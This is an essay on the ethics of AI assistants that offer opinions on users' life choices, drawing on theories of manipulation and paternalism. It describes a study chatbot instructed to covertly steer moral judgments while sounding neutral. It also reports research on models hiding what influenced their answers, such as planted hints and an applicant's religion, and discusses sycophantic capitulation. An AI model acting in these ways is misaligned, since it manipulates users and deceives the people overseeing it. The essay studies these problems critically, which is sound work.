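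Klenk's account has the awkward consequence that an AI assistant might count as manipulative even when it openly gives accurate reasons. Suppose a developer trained an assistant by rewarding it whenever users took its advice. The assistant might learn to give accurate reasons openly simply because users tend to follow advice of that kind. If anecdotes about missed birthdays had worked better, it would have learned to tell those, because the training would have rewarded any reply that users followed, whether or not it revealed reasons. Klenk doubts that machines can aim to reveal reasons, because most of them can't grasp causes, let alone reasons. That argument looks much weaker now that assistants routinely explain and defend their advice, but the worry about training remains. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* similarly warns that generative AI makes people with no bad intentions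 more likely to manipulate others unwittingly.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled a debate between Noggle and another theorist of manipulation, Shlomo Cohen, for September 2026. Developers don't have to wait for agreement, because an assistant can try to avoid anything that would be manipulation under any of these accounts.

### The neutral ethics coach

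Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the steered reply in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and showed each of them eight mildly objectionable acts, such as a manager promoting his relative although she performs badly, or a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him. The participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After each rating they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. Fourteen to sixteen days later, 47 of them rated the acts a third time.

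For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to change the participants' ratings. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a randomly chosen direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four acts, participants chatted about harmless topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, with a chatbot that was not trying to persuade them.

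Teng and colleagues published their instructions to the persuading chatbot. They described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" whose goal was to measure and "subtly influence" the user's rating. They told it to respect the user, keep a calm and neutral tone, and avoid accusations and taking sides. To make someone stricter, it should bring up things like foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives, and to make someone more lenient, things like motives and pressure. They told it to do this through questions and comparisons, and never to say which way it was guiding the conversation.

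The average immorality ratings changed as follows:

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The stricter group is smaller because 21 of the 47 had not rated any of the four discussed acts below 5. Psychologists often report such changes as Cohen's d, which measures them in standard deviations, and conventionally call 0.8 large. For strictness, d was 1.58 right after the conversation and 2.27 at the follow-up, although the abstract gives 2.07 for the largest effect. For leniency in the full group, d was 0.83 and 1.05 at the same two points. The changes seem to have lasted over the two weeks. Teng and colleagues write that the effects also grew stronger, but the ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from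 those right after the conversation. The chatbot had only weak and inconsistent effects on how much punishment people wanted.

It is less clear how much of this came from the steering. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control ratings into high and low ones, and found that neither group shifted during the few minutes of conversation. By the follow-up, though, the high control ratings had fallen too. An honest five-minute discussion of why a manager might promote his relative could also soften a harsh judgment. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed to replace the control chatbot, which talked about pets, with one that discussed the same acts in the same tone without trying to steer anyone.

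Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence. They infer this because participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But someone might notice that a chatbot was nudging her and still like it, so it would have been better to ask participants directly what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

The instructions are more revealing than the averages because they show how easily a developer can make a steering assistant sound neutral. Suppose two participants discussed the same manager, and one had given him a 7 and the other a 3. The first would hear about the pressures on him, and the second about the harm to his staff. The coach would be courteous and seem to take no side with both, and neither participant could discover its aim by rereading her own conversation. OpenAI's rule against steering would forbid such a coach, but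 to enforce it someone would have to read the hidden instructions or compare many conversations. A user therefore can't tell from a neutral tone whether an assistant has no aim or is following instructions like these.

This was manipulation in the sense used by Susser and colleagues, at least when it worked. Noggle's theory fits less easily, because the coach had no view about the right rating and was supposed to raise considerations relevant to how bad an act is. Klenk's account fits better, because the coach chose its side based on the participant's initial rating and would have argued the opposite just as readily. But it was also instructed to make the final rating "more justified and more reflective", so it was not wholly indifferent to reasons.

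No one in the experiment talked to an assistant that stated its opinions openly. If the coach had begun by saying, "I think you're being too hard on this manager, and here is why", participants might have resisted it more, or they might have been swayed just as much. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after a warning about the bias. If openness doesn't weaken an assistant's influence, it still gives the user a fair chance to disagree, but she may need more than a warning to use that chance. Larger experiments on persuasion give better evidence of how much people's views change.

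### How the argued reply can avoid manipulation

In the argued reply, the assistant states its verdict and the value judgment behind it, so its aim is not hidden. She will also naturally assume that it has given her the best arguments it knows for taking the job and that it isn't secretly working for someone else. Both must be true if the assistant is to avoid hidden influence altogether. Suppose her employer provides the assistant, now regrets the offer, and has instructed it to dissuade her. Even if it sent her the argued reply word for word, with every reason true and openly stated, it would still be manipulating her, much as the bribed officials manipulated the smokers. It would have to tell her about the instruction or refuse to follow it. If it draws on something she said months ago, it should mention that too.

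On Noggle's theory, the assistant manipulates her if it tries to give her a belief it considers false or a feeling it considers out of proportion. Saying that she can't spend these years with her children later may make her sad, but it is true and some sadness is appropriate. Describing the two-year-old crying every night would be manipulative, since a loving father will be there. An honest mistake about her chances of another offer would not make the reply manipulative on this theory, though it could on Barnhill's objective standard.

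Klenk's condition is the hardest to check, because it concerns why the assistant chose its reasons. The assistant should include a point because it helps her see what counts for or against the job, and be willing to leave out a more moving point that doesn't. This assumes that the reasons it states are the ones that led to its advice. Klenk suggests testing an app by asking whether its designers would have chosen a feature if it had not revealed reasons to users. A developer could test an assistant in a similar way by adding a touching but irrelevant detail to the user's message. The woman might mention that her younger child's birthday is next Tuesday, which has no bearing on the decision because the travel wouldn't start for months. If the assistant cited the birthday as a reason to decline, it would probably be choosing its points for their effect on her.

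## Whether open argument can still insult or crowd out independent judgment

An assistant could pass that test and still offend her. Even if it hides nothing and chooses every point to help her see the question clearly, she might feel that it thinks she can't run her own life. Neutralists make a similar complaint about governments, even when those governments use no force or trickery.

### Quong on treating adults as incapable

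Quong calls an act paternalistic when someone tries to improve another person's life because he doubts her ability to do it herself. Billingham repeats one of Quong's examples, in which a man has a conference paper to write and his girlfriend offers to take him to his favourite restaurant if he finishes it today. She expects him to watch football otherwise. He loses nothing by the offer and knows why she makes it, but on Quong's definition she is treating him as a child.

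Quong thinks such acts are wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, since citizens are equals partly because they can form, revise and pursue their own conception of the good. He asks perfectionists why people need subsidised opera. If citizens have fair shares of money and judge well, those who would gain from opera will buy tickets. A perfectionist who still wants the subsidy usually has to say that people would choose irrationally or lack willpower, and Quong finds this insulting. He makes an exception for public goods, which markets undersupply even when everyone is rational. But he thinks few perfectionist policies provide such goods, since a theatre, for example, can turn away anyone without a ticket.

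Matthew Kramer objects that subsidies rest on judgments about what people tend to do, not what they are able to do. A shopkeeper makes the same kind of judgment when she sets her prices, and she insults nobody. Billingham replies that Quong counts such tendencies as part of a person's capacity, and that a shopkeeper isn't acting for her customers' good. But the more Quong includes in "capacity", the milder the insult looks. The man can obviously finish his paper. His girlfriend only thinks he probably won't, which he may well think himself, and it is hard to see how this makes him less than her equal.

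In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wall replies by comparing the good with justice. People make mistakes about both, and governments enforce disputed views of justice on citizens who reject them. A landlord may sincerely believe he is entitled to turn away tenants of another race. The law presumes that he is wrong, but it doesn't deny that he is capable of moral thought. Wall argues that a state which supports valuable pursuits likewise presumes only that people can make mistakes.

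A neutralist could answer that the state has to settle what people owe each other, whereas how someone spends her evenings is her own business. That is a reasonable answer, but it changes the complaint to one about meddling, which the government could do even if it thought very highly of her judgment. Tahzib describes an objection of this kind from Kramer, who compares a government that tries to improve its citizens to a village busybody who gives her neighbours homemade fudge to inspire them to live properly. Tahzib replies that this begs the question against perfectionists who think the state has a duty to improve people's lives.

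An AI company can't easily use Tahzib's reply, because few people think a company has a duty to improve its customers. It has to rely on their requests instead. When the woman asked whether she should take the promotion, she made the question the assistant's business. She also gave it a reason to answer that doesn't involve doubting her judgment, since people with excellent judgment ask for second opinions too. But if a company trained its assistant to give verdicts because it believed that most people choose badly, its policy would be paternalistic on Quong's definition, even if the assistant only answered people who asked.

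*Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) also argues, against Quong, that a state doesn't lower anyone's moral status by acting on a justified doubt about their abilities. It adds that general laws have an advantage over paternalism between individuals because they single nobody out. An assistant lacks this advantage when it tells one woman what it thinks of her plans. Knowing her circumstances makes its advice more useful, but it also makes a tactless remark more personal.

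### Tsai on reasons that intrude

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving reasons, which philosophers often treat as a model of respect, can sometimes be paternalistic. In his main example, quoted by Galley (2026) in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Claire has been admitted to several law schools and philosophy PhD programmes and has a month to choose. Her father, Peter, thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake and doesn't trust her to consider everything she should. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data, labour market forecasts and testimonials about how women fare in each profession. He makes it plain that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to her changing his mind.

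Peter doesn't lie or threaten, and Claire can see what he is trying to do. Tsai thinks he still treats her paternalistically because he distrusts her ability to gather and weigh the evidence, lets her see that distrust, and interrupts before she has thought the decision through for herself. The timing matters because, in a month, Claire might have found the same statistics and decided what they were worth. Tsai thinks the decision now won't be fully her own, whichever course she chooses.

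Other philosophers disagree about what makes such persuasion wrong. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts Tsai's claim that giving reasons isn't always respectful, but holds that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that if persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, roughly meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve what she knows or believes. These views lead to different conclusions if Claire asks her father to bring her everything he can find. He then does nothing against her will, however little he trusts her. But he may still do some of her inquiring for her, like a friend who fills in a crossword answer when you asked for a hint.

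The woman asked for the argued reply about the promotion, so it isn't against her will. Whether it cuts her thinking short depends on how far she has got. If she has been making lists for a fortnight, there is little left to interrupt, but if the offer arrived an hour ago, the assistant could easily give her a conclusion before she has noticed what she thinks. The assistant can find out by asking when the offer came and when she has to answer.

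Galley thinks Peter's faults lie in how he tries to persuade Claire, not in persuasion itself. Anyone who tries to persuade another person must distrust that person's reasoning a little, because offering reasons to someone who had already weighed them all correctly would be pointless. Peter's distrust is excessive, as Claire can tell from the amount of material and his hurry. He could instead have mentioned one article she might have missed, admitted that the decision was hers and listened to her case for philosophy. He would still have met Tsai's three conditions to some degree, but few people would have objected.

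Tsai himself says that hedges and prefaces can make persuasion more respectful, and the argued reply has several. The assistant also says what could change its answer. That statement needs to be true, though, because Galley thinks Peter wrongs Claire largely by refusing to consider her reasons while expecting her to consider his. He also warns against an "authoritative air", as when a persuader gives his reasons and then tells the other person to stop arguing and think about them. An assistant would rarely say that, but it could discourage a user from answering back just by sounding certain.

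An assistant can also fail by giving in too quickly. Suppose the woman objects that three years isn't very long, and the assistant immediately says she is right and should take the job. It has changed its verdict without weighing what she said, the way someone might agree with an angry customer to calm him down. Galley borrows P. F. Strawson's term "objective attitude" for treating a person as something to manage rather than someone to reason with. Giving in to flatter her shows this attitude as much as Peter's refusal to listen does. If the assistant still thinks the three years matter, respect for her requires it to say so and explain why.

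### When withholding an argument is the insult

Galley also argues that declining to argue can be paternalistic. In one example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner. The waitress, Rebecca, is pregnant and tells him that she will refuse all vaccines for her child because the government has falsified the science. David has with him the evidence he will present to his audience later that day, but he says nothing to Rebecca because he thinks she is incapable of weighing it. Galley considers this paternalistic because David substitutes his own judgment of what she can understand for hers. Galley thinks he should have attributed her view to an error in her reasoning, such as relying on bad sources, which better evidence might correct.

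The example isn't entirely convincing. Rebecca is at work and can't easily walk away from a customer who wants to correct her, so David has a good reason to keep quiet that has nothing to do with her intelligence. Galley allows for this, because his objection applies only to people who hold back out of distrust. Still, he seems right that it would be insulting for Rebecca to learn why David actually said nothing.

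A developer might make its assistant neutral because it fears users would adopt a verdict without thinking. This is one of the better arguments for neutrality, but it rests on a low opinion of how users handle reasons. If the developer also wants to protect them from bad decisions, its policy is paternalistic on Quong's definition, although Quong is a critic of perfectionism. Seana Shiffrin gives an example even closer to this policy, in which someone refuses to help a friend with a carpentry project because she thinks he relies too much on others and ought to learn to work alone. Shiffrin says a flat refusal for this reason is paternalistic, but explaining the reason and persuading him to do it himself is not.

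An assistant that withholds its view from the woman so that she learns to decide for herself is like someone who refuses to help with the carpentry. It would do better to admit that it has a leaning and explain why it is holding back. The developer can fairly reply that its rule covers all users and implies nothing about any one of them. *Paternalism at a Distance* finds the same advantage in general laws. Covering everyone makes the rule less insulting, but it doesn't make it more respectful than an argued reply to a request, which also singles nobody out for distrust.

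In *A Conversive Theory of Respect*, Pettit gives a more positive reason to argue. He thinks that respecting people as equals means having a robust commitment to treat them as partners in conversation, by giving them reasons rather than using whatever works to get them to believe or do things. If he is right, telling someone openly that you think she is mistaken is one way of treating her as an equal. It doesn't follow that we owe everyone our opinion of their choices, since a good partner in conversation also notices when the other person has changed the subject.

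### Cholbi on respecting imperfect reasoners

Cholbi (2020), in *Equal Respect for Rational Agency*, argues that we should respect people because they are imperfectly rational. On his view, the many biases psychologists have found in human choice don't undermine respect for people's rationality. He imagines a machine like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, that always finds the best means to its programmed ends. Choosing well is never difficult for it, so it has no reason to care whether it does. People care because they often get things wrong and know it. Cholbi thinks this aspiration to govern their lives by reason, which nearly everyone has to some degree, is the basis for equal respect.

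This strengthens Wall's reply to Quong. If fallibility is part of why people deserve respect, an adviser doesn't insult someone by supposing that she might be wrong. It also suggests why the woman might welcome an argued reply. She asked because she wants to get the decision right, and the assistant takes that wish seriously when it tells her which option it thinks has better reasons behind it.

But Cholbi also thinks that respect involves leaving people alone. He says we respect the Iguazu Falls or the Apollo 11 lunar lander mainly by letting them be. This comparison is of little help with someone who asks for advice, but it is more relevant once she has made her choice. Cholbi holds that we should respect even people's irrational choices, because those choices are part of their effort to govern their own lives. He adds that people reasonably differ over how much reasoning a good life needs.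 Someone who likes to decide quickly and by instinct isn't failing at anything, and an assistant that made her deliberate for an hour would be imposing its own view of how to live.

Cholbi takes a further requirement from the philosopher Ian Carter, who holds that we should treat other people as "opaque". Outside special settings, such as a psychiatric assessment for a court, we shouldn't assess how well people reason to decide how to treat them. An assistant could easily break this rule. It might guess from the woman's spelling that she has little education, and give her a bare verdict where it would have given a lawyer its reasons and doubts, and neither of them would find out. To find out how much detail she would like, the assistant can ask her, as it would ask the lawyer.

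### Asked, unasked and already decided

In the original example, the woman asks whether she should take the job, so a reply that argues for an answer doesn't intrude. It would intrude if she had written that she was still making up her mind and wanted to know only what she had overlooked. The assistant should then mention the children's ages or the rarity of such posts without saying whether she should take the job, because she has asked it only to point out omissions and is weighing the considerations herself.

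Now suppose the offer has convinced her to leave the company altogether, and all she asks for is a resignation letter. If the assistant told her that she was giving up work she loved and ought to think again, it would behave much as Peter does. It would assume that she hadn't thought about the most obvious cost of her decision, show her that it assumed this, and reopen a question that she had closed. It knows far less about her than Peter knows about Claire, so it has even less excuse. As with the tobacco company's business plan, however, it should mention a specific fact that she may have missed. If she had said earlier that the company pays bonuses in April to people still on its staff, it might write:

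> Here is the letter, giving 20 March as your last day. You said that bonuses go out in April to people who are still employed, so leaving in March might cost you yours. If you've already taken that into account, the letter is ready to send.

This expresses a little distrust, since she may already know about the bonus. But it is the mild kind Galley defends, and it concerns a date rather than how she ought to live. She can act on it or ignore it in a few seconds.

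In a third version she has accepted the promotion and asks how to tell her children. Arguing against the job would intrude more here than in the other cases, because it would do her little good and might spoil the talk she has to have with them that evening. The assistant should help her find words that a four-year-old will understand. If she then asks whether she made a mistake, she has raised the question herself, and it would be evasive to tell her that only she can judge. But people who ask this after a decision sometimes want a judgment and sometimes want reassurance, so the assistant could ask whether she is thinking of changing her mind. If she is, it can argue as openly as before. If she isn't, it can still answer truthfully, perhaps by saying that it would have leaned the other way but that her reasons were good.

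What a user asks for usually determines whether advice is intrusive, but not always. If she asks about something else and reveals that she is about to do something dangerous, an assistant should speak up, for reasons that have little to do with what makes a good life. Accepting or resigning from a job is not nearly that dangerous.

### Dworkin and the ethical environment

Even if each of these conversations respects the user, their combined effect might be troubling. Ronald Dworkin, who held that people have a right to ethical independence, accepted that nobody can escape the examples, exhortations and celebrations of other people's ideas about how to live. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he insisted that this ethical environment should arise "organically by the decisions of millions of people" who are free to choose, and that political majorities should not impose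 it.

Taken literally, this demand doesn't apply to an AI company. Dworkin was objecting to majorities that use the power of the state, and he counted exhortation as a normal part of life. A preacher with a huge congregation doesn't violate anyone's ethical independence, but a government would if it ordered AI companies to favour family life in their assistants' advice. If a company chose to train its assistant that way, no majority would have imposed the preference, but it wouldn't have arisen from the decisions of millions either, because a small group of employees would have chosen it. If the assistant picked up the preference from its training by accident, nobody would have chosen it.

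Each user who consults the assistant decides only to get some advice for herself, not that everyone else should hear the same opinion. This weakens a defense one could offer, that the assistant's influence comes from millions of free decisions.

An assistant can change what a society does without pressing anyone harder than a friend would. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a million parents get an offer like the woman's in a single year, and that half would accept it without advice. Suppose also that advice changes the minds of one in ten of those who hear the opposite of what they had planned. If they all ask friends, and the friends are evenly divided, 25,000 parents switch to declining and 25,000 switch to accepting, so 500,000 still accept. If they all ask an assistant that always says to decline, 50,000 switch to declining and only 450,000 accept. Advice changes 50,000 minds in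 both cases, but it changes the total only when the assistant always leans the same way.

Such a change would also affect people who never consulted the assistant. If many more parents turned down jobs that involve travel, some employers might cut the travel, and others might stop offering these jobs to parents. Raz would have reason to worry about this too, since it could leave people with fewer good options. Even a user who rejected the assistant's verdict couldn't take a job that her employer no longer offered to mothers.

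Competition between companies might not restore the variety. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* found that nearly all the models it compared leaned the same way on political questions by default. If they also agreed about work and family, a parent who sought a second opinion from a rival product would probably get the same one.

To find out whether assistants make people's opinions more alike, researchers have to measure the spread of opinions, because the average can stay the same while everyone moves towards it. In the Hong Kong experiment, the neutral ethics coach was built to push people's ratings towards the middle. Two weeks later, the average gap between the ratings it was meant to raise and those it was meant to lower had roughly halved. Because of the coach's design, and because some of the narrowing was probably ordinary drift, this is weak evidence about what ordinary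 assistants do. But it suggests that an assistant could draw people's moral judgments together while appearing to take no side.

### Neutral answers at the same scale

A neutral assistant might therefore threaten independence too. It would give a million parents roughly the same list of considerations, along with any slant in its wording, such as the remark about leaving a lot to the children's father. The parents might reach different decisions, but few would think of something the list left out, such as what three years of travel would do to their marriage.

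In discussing state neutrality, Tahzib notes that almost all philosophers reject neutrality of consequences, the requirement that policies not make any way of life more successful or popular than others. Every law has such effects, so no state could comply. Most neutralists ask only that the state's justifications be neutral. But neutralists who object to an assistant arguing for its value judgments because of its scale are objecting to the consequences. They must then apply the same standard to a neutral assistant, which will also fail it to some extent.

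Tahzib treats neutrality as a matter of degree that covers consequences, justifications and intentions together. On that view, a careful survey is more neutral than a verdict, though not perfectly neutral. Suppose that slanted wording in the survey moved one in a hundred of the parents who would otherwise have accepted, while the verdict moved one in ten. The survey would change 5,000 decisions and the verdict 50,000. The neutral assistant probably does better on the narrow question of which assistant has less influence over how a society lives.

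That advantage shrinks if the reason-giving assistant doesn't tell everyone the same thing. It could ask each parent what the work means to them and how they feel about being away, and then advise some to accept and others to decline. Its advice would vary, as the friends' advice does, and would reflect differences between the parents. The assistant would lean the same way every time only where it relied on its own ranking of family above work. A developer could also preserve variety by giving copies of the assistant different values at random. But then the advice a woman received would depend partly on which copy she happened to reach, and she could reasonably feel that the developer had used her decision to serve a social aim.

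A developer could also make this advice less secret by publishing how often its assistant recommended accepting or declining in large samples of similar cases, without revealing anyone's conversation. Critics could then dispute a lean in public, as they can with a government campaign. Counting verdicts is easier than measuring the influence of a neutral survey, which would require comparing what people decided after reading it with what they would have decided otherwise.

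## Whether the stated reasons are the assistant's real reasons

Counting an assistant's verdicts could show that it usually advises parents to turn down jobs with a lot of travel, but not why. In the argued reply, the assistant says that its confidence depends heavily on how highly it values being close to small children. But if it would have told a father to take the same job, the mother's sex affected the advice and the assistant didn't mention it. She could then dispute the value of these years at home without addressing the factor that changed the advice.

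We can ask that an adviser's reasons be good, that she accept them, and that they be what led her to her view. Suppose the woman also consults Ruth, a retired colleague. Ruth tells her to decline, because the children will soon be at school and another offer may come. Both points are sound and Ruth believes them, but her opinion came from her own experience. She travelled all through her son's childhood, the two of them barely speak now, and she would tell any parent of small children to stay at home.

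Galston's standard of full explanation seems to count against Ruth, since she didn't mention her son. But whether she has failed to respect the woman depends on what happens when her arguments face serious objections.

Suppose the woman answers that her company fills such a post about once in ten years. If Ruth then reconsiders, her view now depends on her arguments, whatever first led her to it. Similarly, a mathematician may guess a theorem years before finding the proof, and nobody thinks less of the proof. But if Ruth just keeps producing new arguments, the woman is answering reasons that Ruth's view doesn't depend on, and Ruth should mention her son. Respect requires that an adviser's view dep

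 on the stated reasons now, even if the view came first, or that the adviser admit what else it depends on.

Respect for users more strictly requires that the assistant accept the reasons it gives. Schwartzman (2008) starts from the idea that deceiving people is usually wrong, so judges should be truthful about the reasons for their decisions, though he notes that this principle is surprisingly controversial. A University of Virginia School of Law discussion of the subject considers why US Supreme Court Justice Lewis Powell joined an opinion by his colleague Harry Blackmun. Powell agreed with the outcome, and he may have found Blackmun's reasoning sufficient but preferred a different rationale, which would put him in roughly Ruth's position. Or he may have rejected the reasoning and signed because he wanted Blackmun's support in another case. An adviser who did that would be presenting an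 argument she thinks is bad as her own.

A speaker may argue from premises she doesn't share if she says so. Rawls called this reasoning from conjecture, and Schwartzman defends it against the objection that it is insincere. So an assistant that doubts that the Sabbath matters can reason from a devout user's belief that it does.

Motives matter even when an adviser believes everything she says, because they affect which arguments she looks for. *Motive Matters* describes someone who opposes affirmative action only because he dislikes Black people, but who could borrow the arguments of people who oppose it on reasonable grounds. The paper distinguishes him from people who disagree "for good reasons, not merely with good reasons". If Ruth wanted the promotion for her nephew, she might believe each of her arguments and never look for one on the other side. Knowing about the nephew would help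 the woman guess which arguments were missing.

### Whether a model accepts its own reasons

Philosophers dispute whether a language model believes anything, but a developer can ask the more practical question of whether the model relies on a reason in other cases and acts on it. An assistant that cites the value of early childhood to mothers, but not to fathers who ask the same question, doesn't accept that reason in any useful sense.

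Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for mismatches between what models say and what they choose. They gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife, and scored the answers on Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. About 86% of the answers fell in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for human adults. Some models gave these top-stage justifications for choices that Kasat and colleagues matched to lower stages. This evidence is limited because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it at any stage. Across all the models, justifications and choices were fairly strongly associated.

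A model can also judge an act wrong and do it anyway. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that two open models, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1, did this when a scenario gave them an incentive. After being asked to think about what was at stake, OLMo-3 made about 72% as many violating choices as it did after an equally long task with no moral content. Llama-3.1 made about 30% as many. The proportions were nearly the same without the incentive, so thinking about the stakes seems to help in general, not just against temptation. Moral reasons do have some influence on these models' choices, but a user can't assume that a model will act on every judgment it states.

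### Planting a hint

An explanation is faithful if the stated reason matches what produced the model's answer. Researchers often test this by planting something that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models this way, which write out their thinking before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer.

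Models followed written hints in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The reasoning acknowledged using a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but following a professor only 53.9% of the time and following the model's own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. A user who happens to reveal which way she is leaning is more like the professor than the answer key, because both create pressure to agree with someone.

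Young was extending a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, which, by his account, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because his hints were more explicit, the model had changed or his grader was more generous. Grading his 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. These percentages are therefore better evidence of which influences models tend to leave out than of how honest any model is in general.

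Users mostly read the answer, not the reasoning before it. When Young searched both for keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young calls this suppression. Brevity may partly explain it, since he had told the models to select exactly one option, and a short answer to an exam question leaves little room to mention a hint. A user who asks for advice wants the explanation as much as the verdict, so the same omission would matter more to them.

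*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that explanations can be unfaithful on standard test questions, even without a planted hint. Incomplete explanations can still be useful. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating written reasoning as a scratchpad that models use for demanding tasks, and argues that most safety work may not need it to be complete. That is reasonable for someone watching for a cyberattack that a model has to plan in several steps. But a model can favour family life without planning anything, so its written reasoning may not show that preference.

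### Moral judgments and hidden influences

On moral questions, an outside influence can also change the reasoning itself, which makes the influence harder to notice. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models, including GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models, moral and factual questions with two possible answers. They then added a remark that experts or most people favoured one answer, but gave no argument for it. With the strongest wording, models abandoned 37.1% of the moral answers that had agreed with the benchmark. Asking them to reason first raised this to 50.7%.

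Kim and Flanigan classified 500 of the written explanations from cases where a model had given in to a misleading remark. On factual questions, the model had often reasoned to the right answer and then given the wrong one, which a careful reader could catch. On moral questions, this happened in only 16% of cases. In 81.6%, the remark had already distorted the reasoning, so a reader would find no contradiction between the argument and the verdict.

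Kim and Flanigan also conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad, because the models followed helpful and misleading remarks equally often. This is doubtful, because before any pressure the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) used a selection of questions from the same benchmark, and their models matched the majority of human annotators on 79% to 89% of them. Kim and Flanigan may have introduced an error when they turned the questions into pairs of options. If a model's first answers are no better than chance, "helpful" and "misleading" remarks both just oppose whatever it happened to say. Still, a bare endorsement changed many verdicts, and the reasons the models gave changed with them.

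The worry about the user's sex has a closer parallel in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on decisions about job candidates, loans and university applicants, using pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its stated reason for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were an insurmountable problem, while its reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

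Either loan explanation would look fine to someone who saw only that one. The same could happen with the promotion. An assistant could truthfully tell a mother that these years won't come back and a father that jobs like this are rare.

### How well models report their own weightings

The argued reply makes a more specific claim, that one value accounts for much of the assistant's confidence. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested claims of this kind. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), researchers picked random weights for five attributes of the options in a choice, as if someone choosing a flat cared a great deal about light and very little about price. They trained two models on 5,000 choices made with such weights, without showing the models the weights, and then asked them how much each attribute had counted.

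The reports correlated with the weights that actually drove the choices at 0.54 and 0.50, which means they captured about a quarter of the variation. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, and the models became better at reporting weights that the researchers hadn't given them. *Self-Interpretability* rates the trained models as about as accurate as people, so Ruth might do no better if we asked her how much her son had influenced her.

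A model can report accurately on itself without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer only because training taught it to say so. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore counts a report as introspective only if changing the internal state would change the report. An assistant trained on texts that describe it as caring about families might keep saying so even after the weight it gives to families in its judgments had changed.

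### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also look inside the model instead of relying on its explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn the model's internal activity at a given moment into English, and a second copy to rebuild that activity from the English alone. The better the rebuilt version matches the original, the more information about that activity the text must contain.

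In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line in its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but texts produced from its internal activity did mention it. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those texts and fed the difference back into the model, it gave odd numbers more often. This showed that an influence the model hadn't stated had affected its answer.

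Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can contain enough information to identify an internal state while wrongly describing what the state does. They argue that the odd-number test shows that the state affects the choice, but that the state could be a belief, a copy of the instruction or just a tendency towards certain outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the texts often contain invented details, and they read the texts for recurring themes. A theme such as "mother, small children, guilt" would show a developer what the assistant had registered about the woman's message, but not whether her sex had influenced the advice more than her children's ages. To find that out, the developer would have to change one of these details in the message and see whether the advice changed.

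*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that could identify moral categories from a model's internal activity. A model can represent a consideration without giving it much weight, but developers still have good reason to keep improving these methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may reveal less.

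### Where the assistant's values came from

Suppose the explanation is faithful, and the assistant did advise the woman to decline because it places such a high value on closeness to small children. She could still ask why it does, and the answer lies in how people at a company decided to train it. Kasat and colleagues suggest that raters reward answers that invoke rights and principles, so models learn the vocabulary whether or not it guides their choices. This is plausible, but their comparison found no significant effect of training type on the stage of reasoning.

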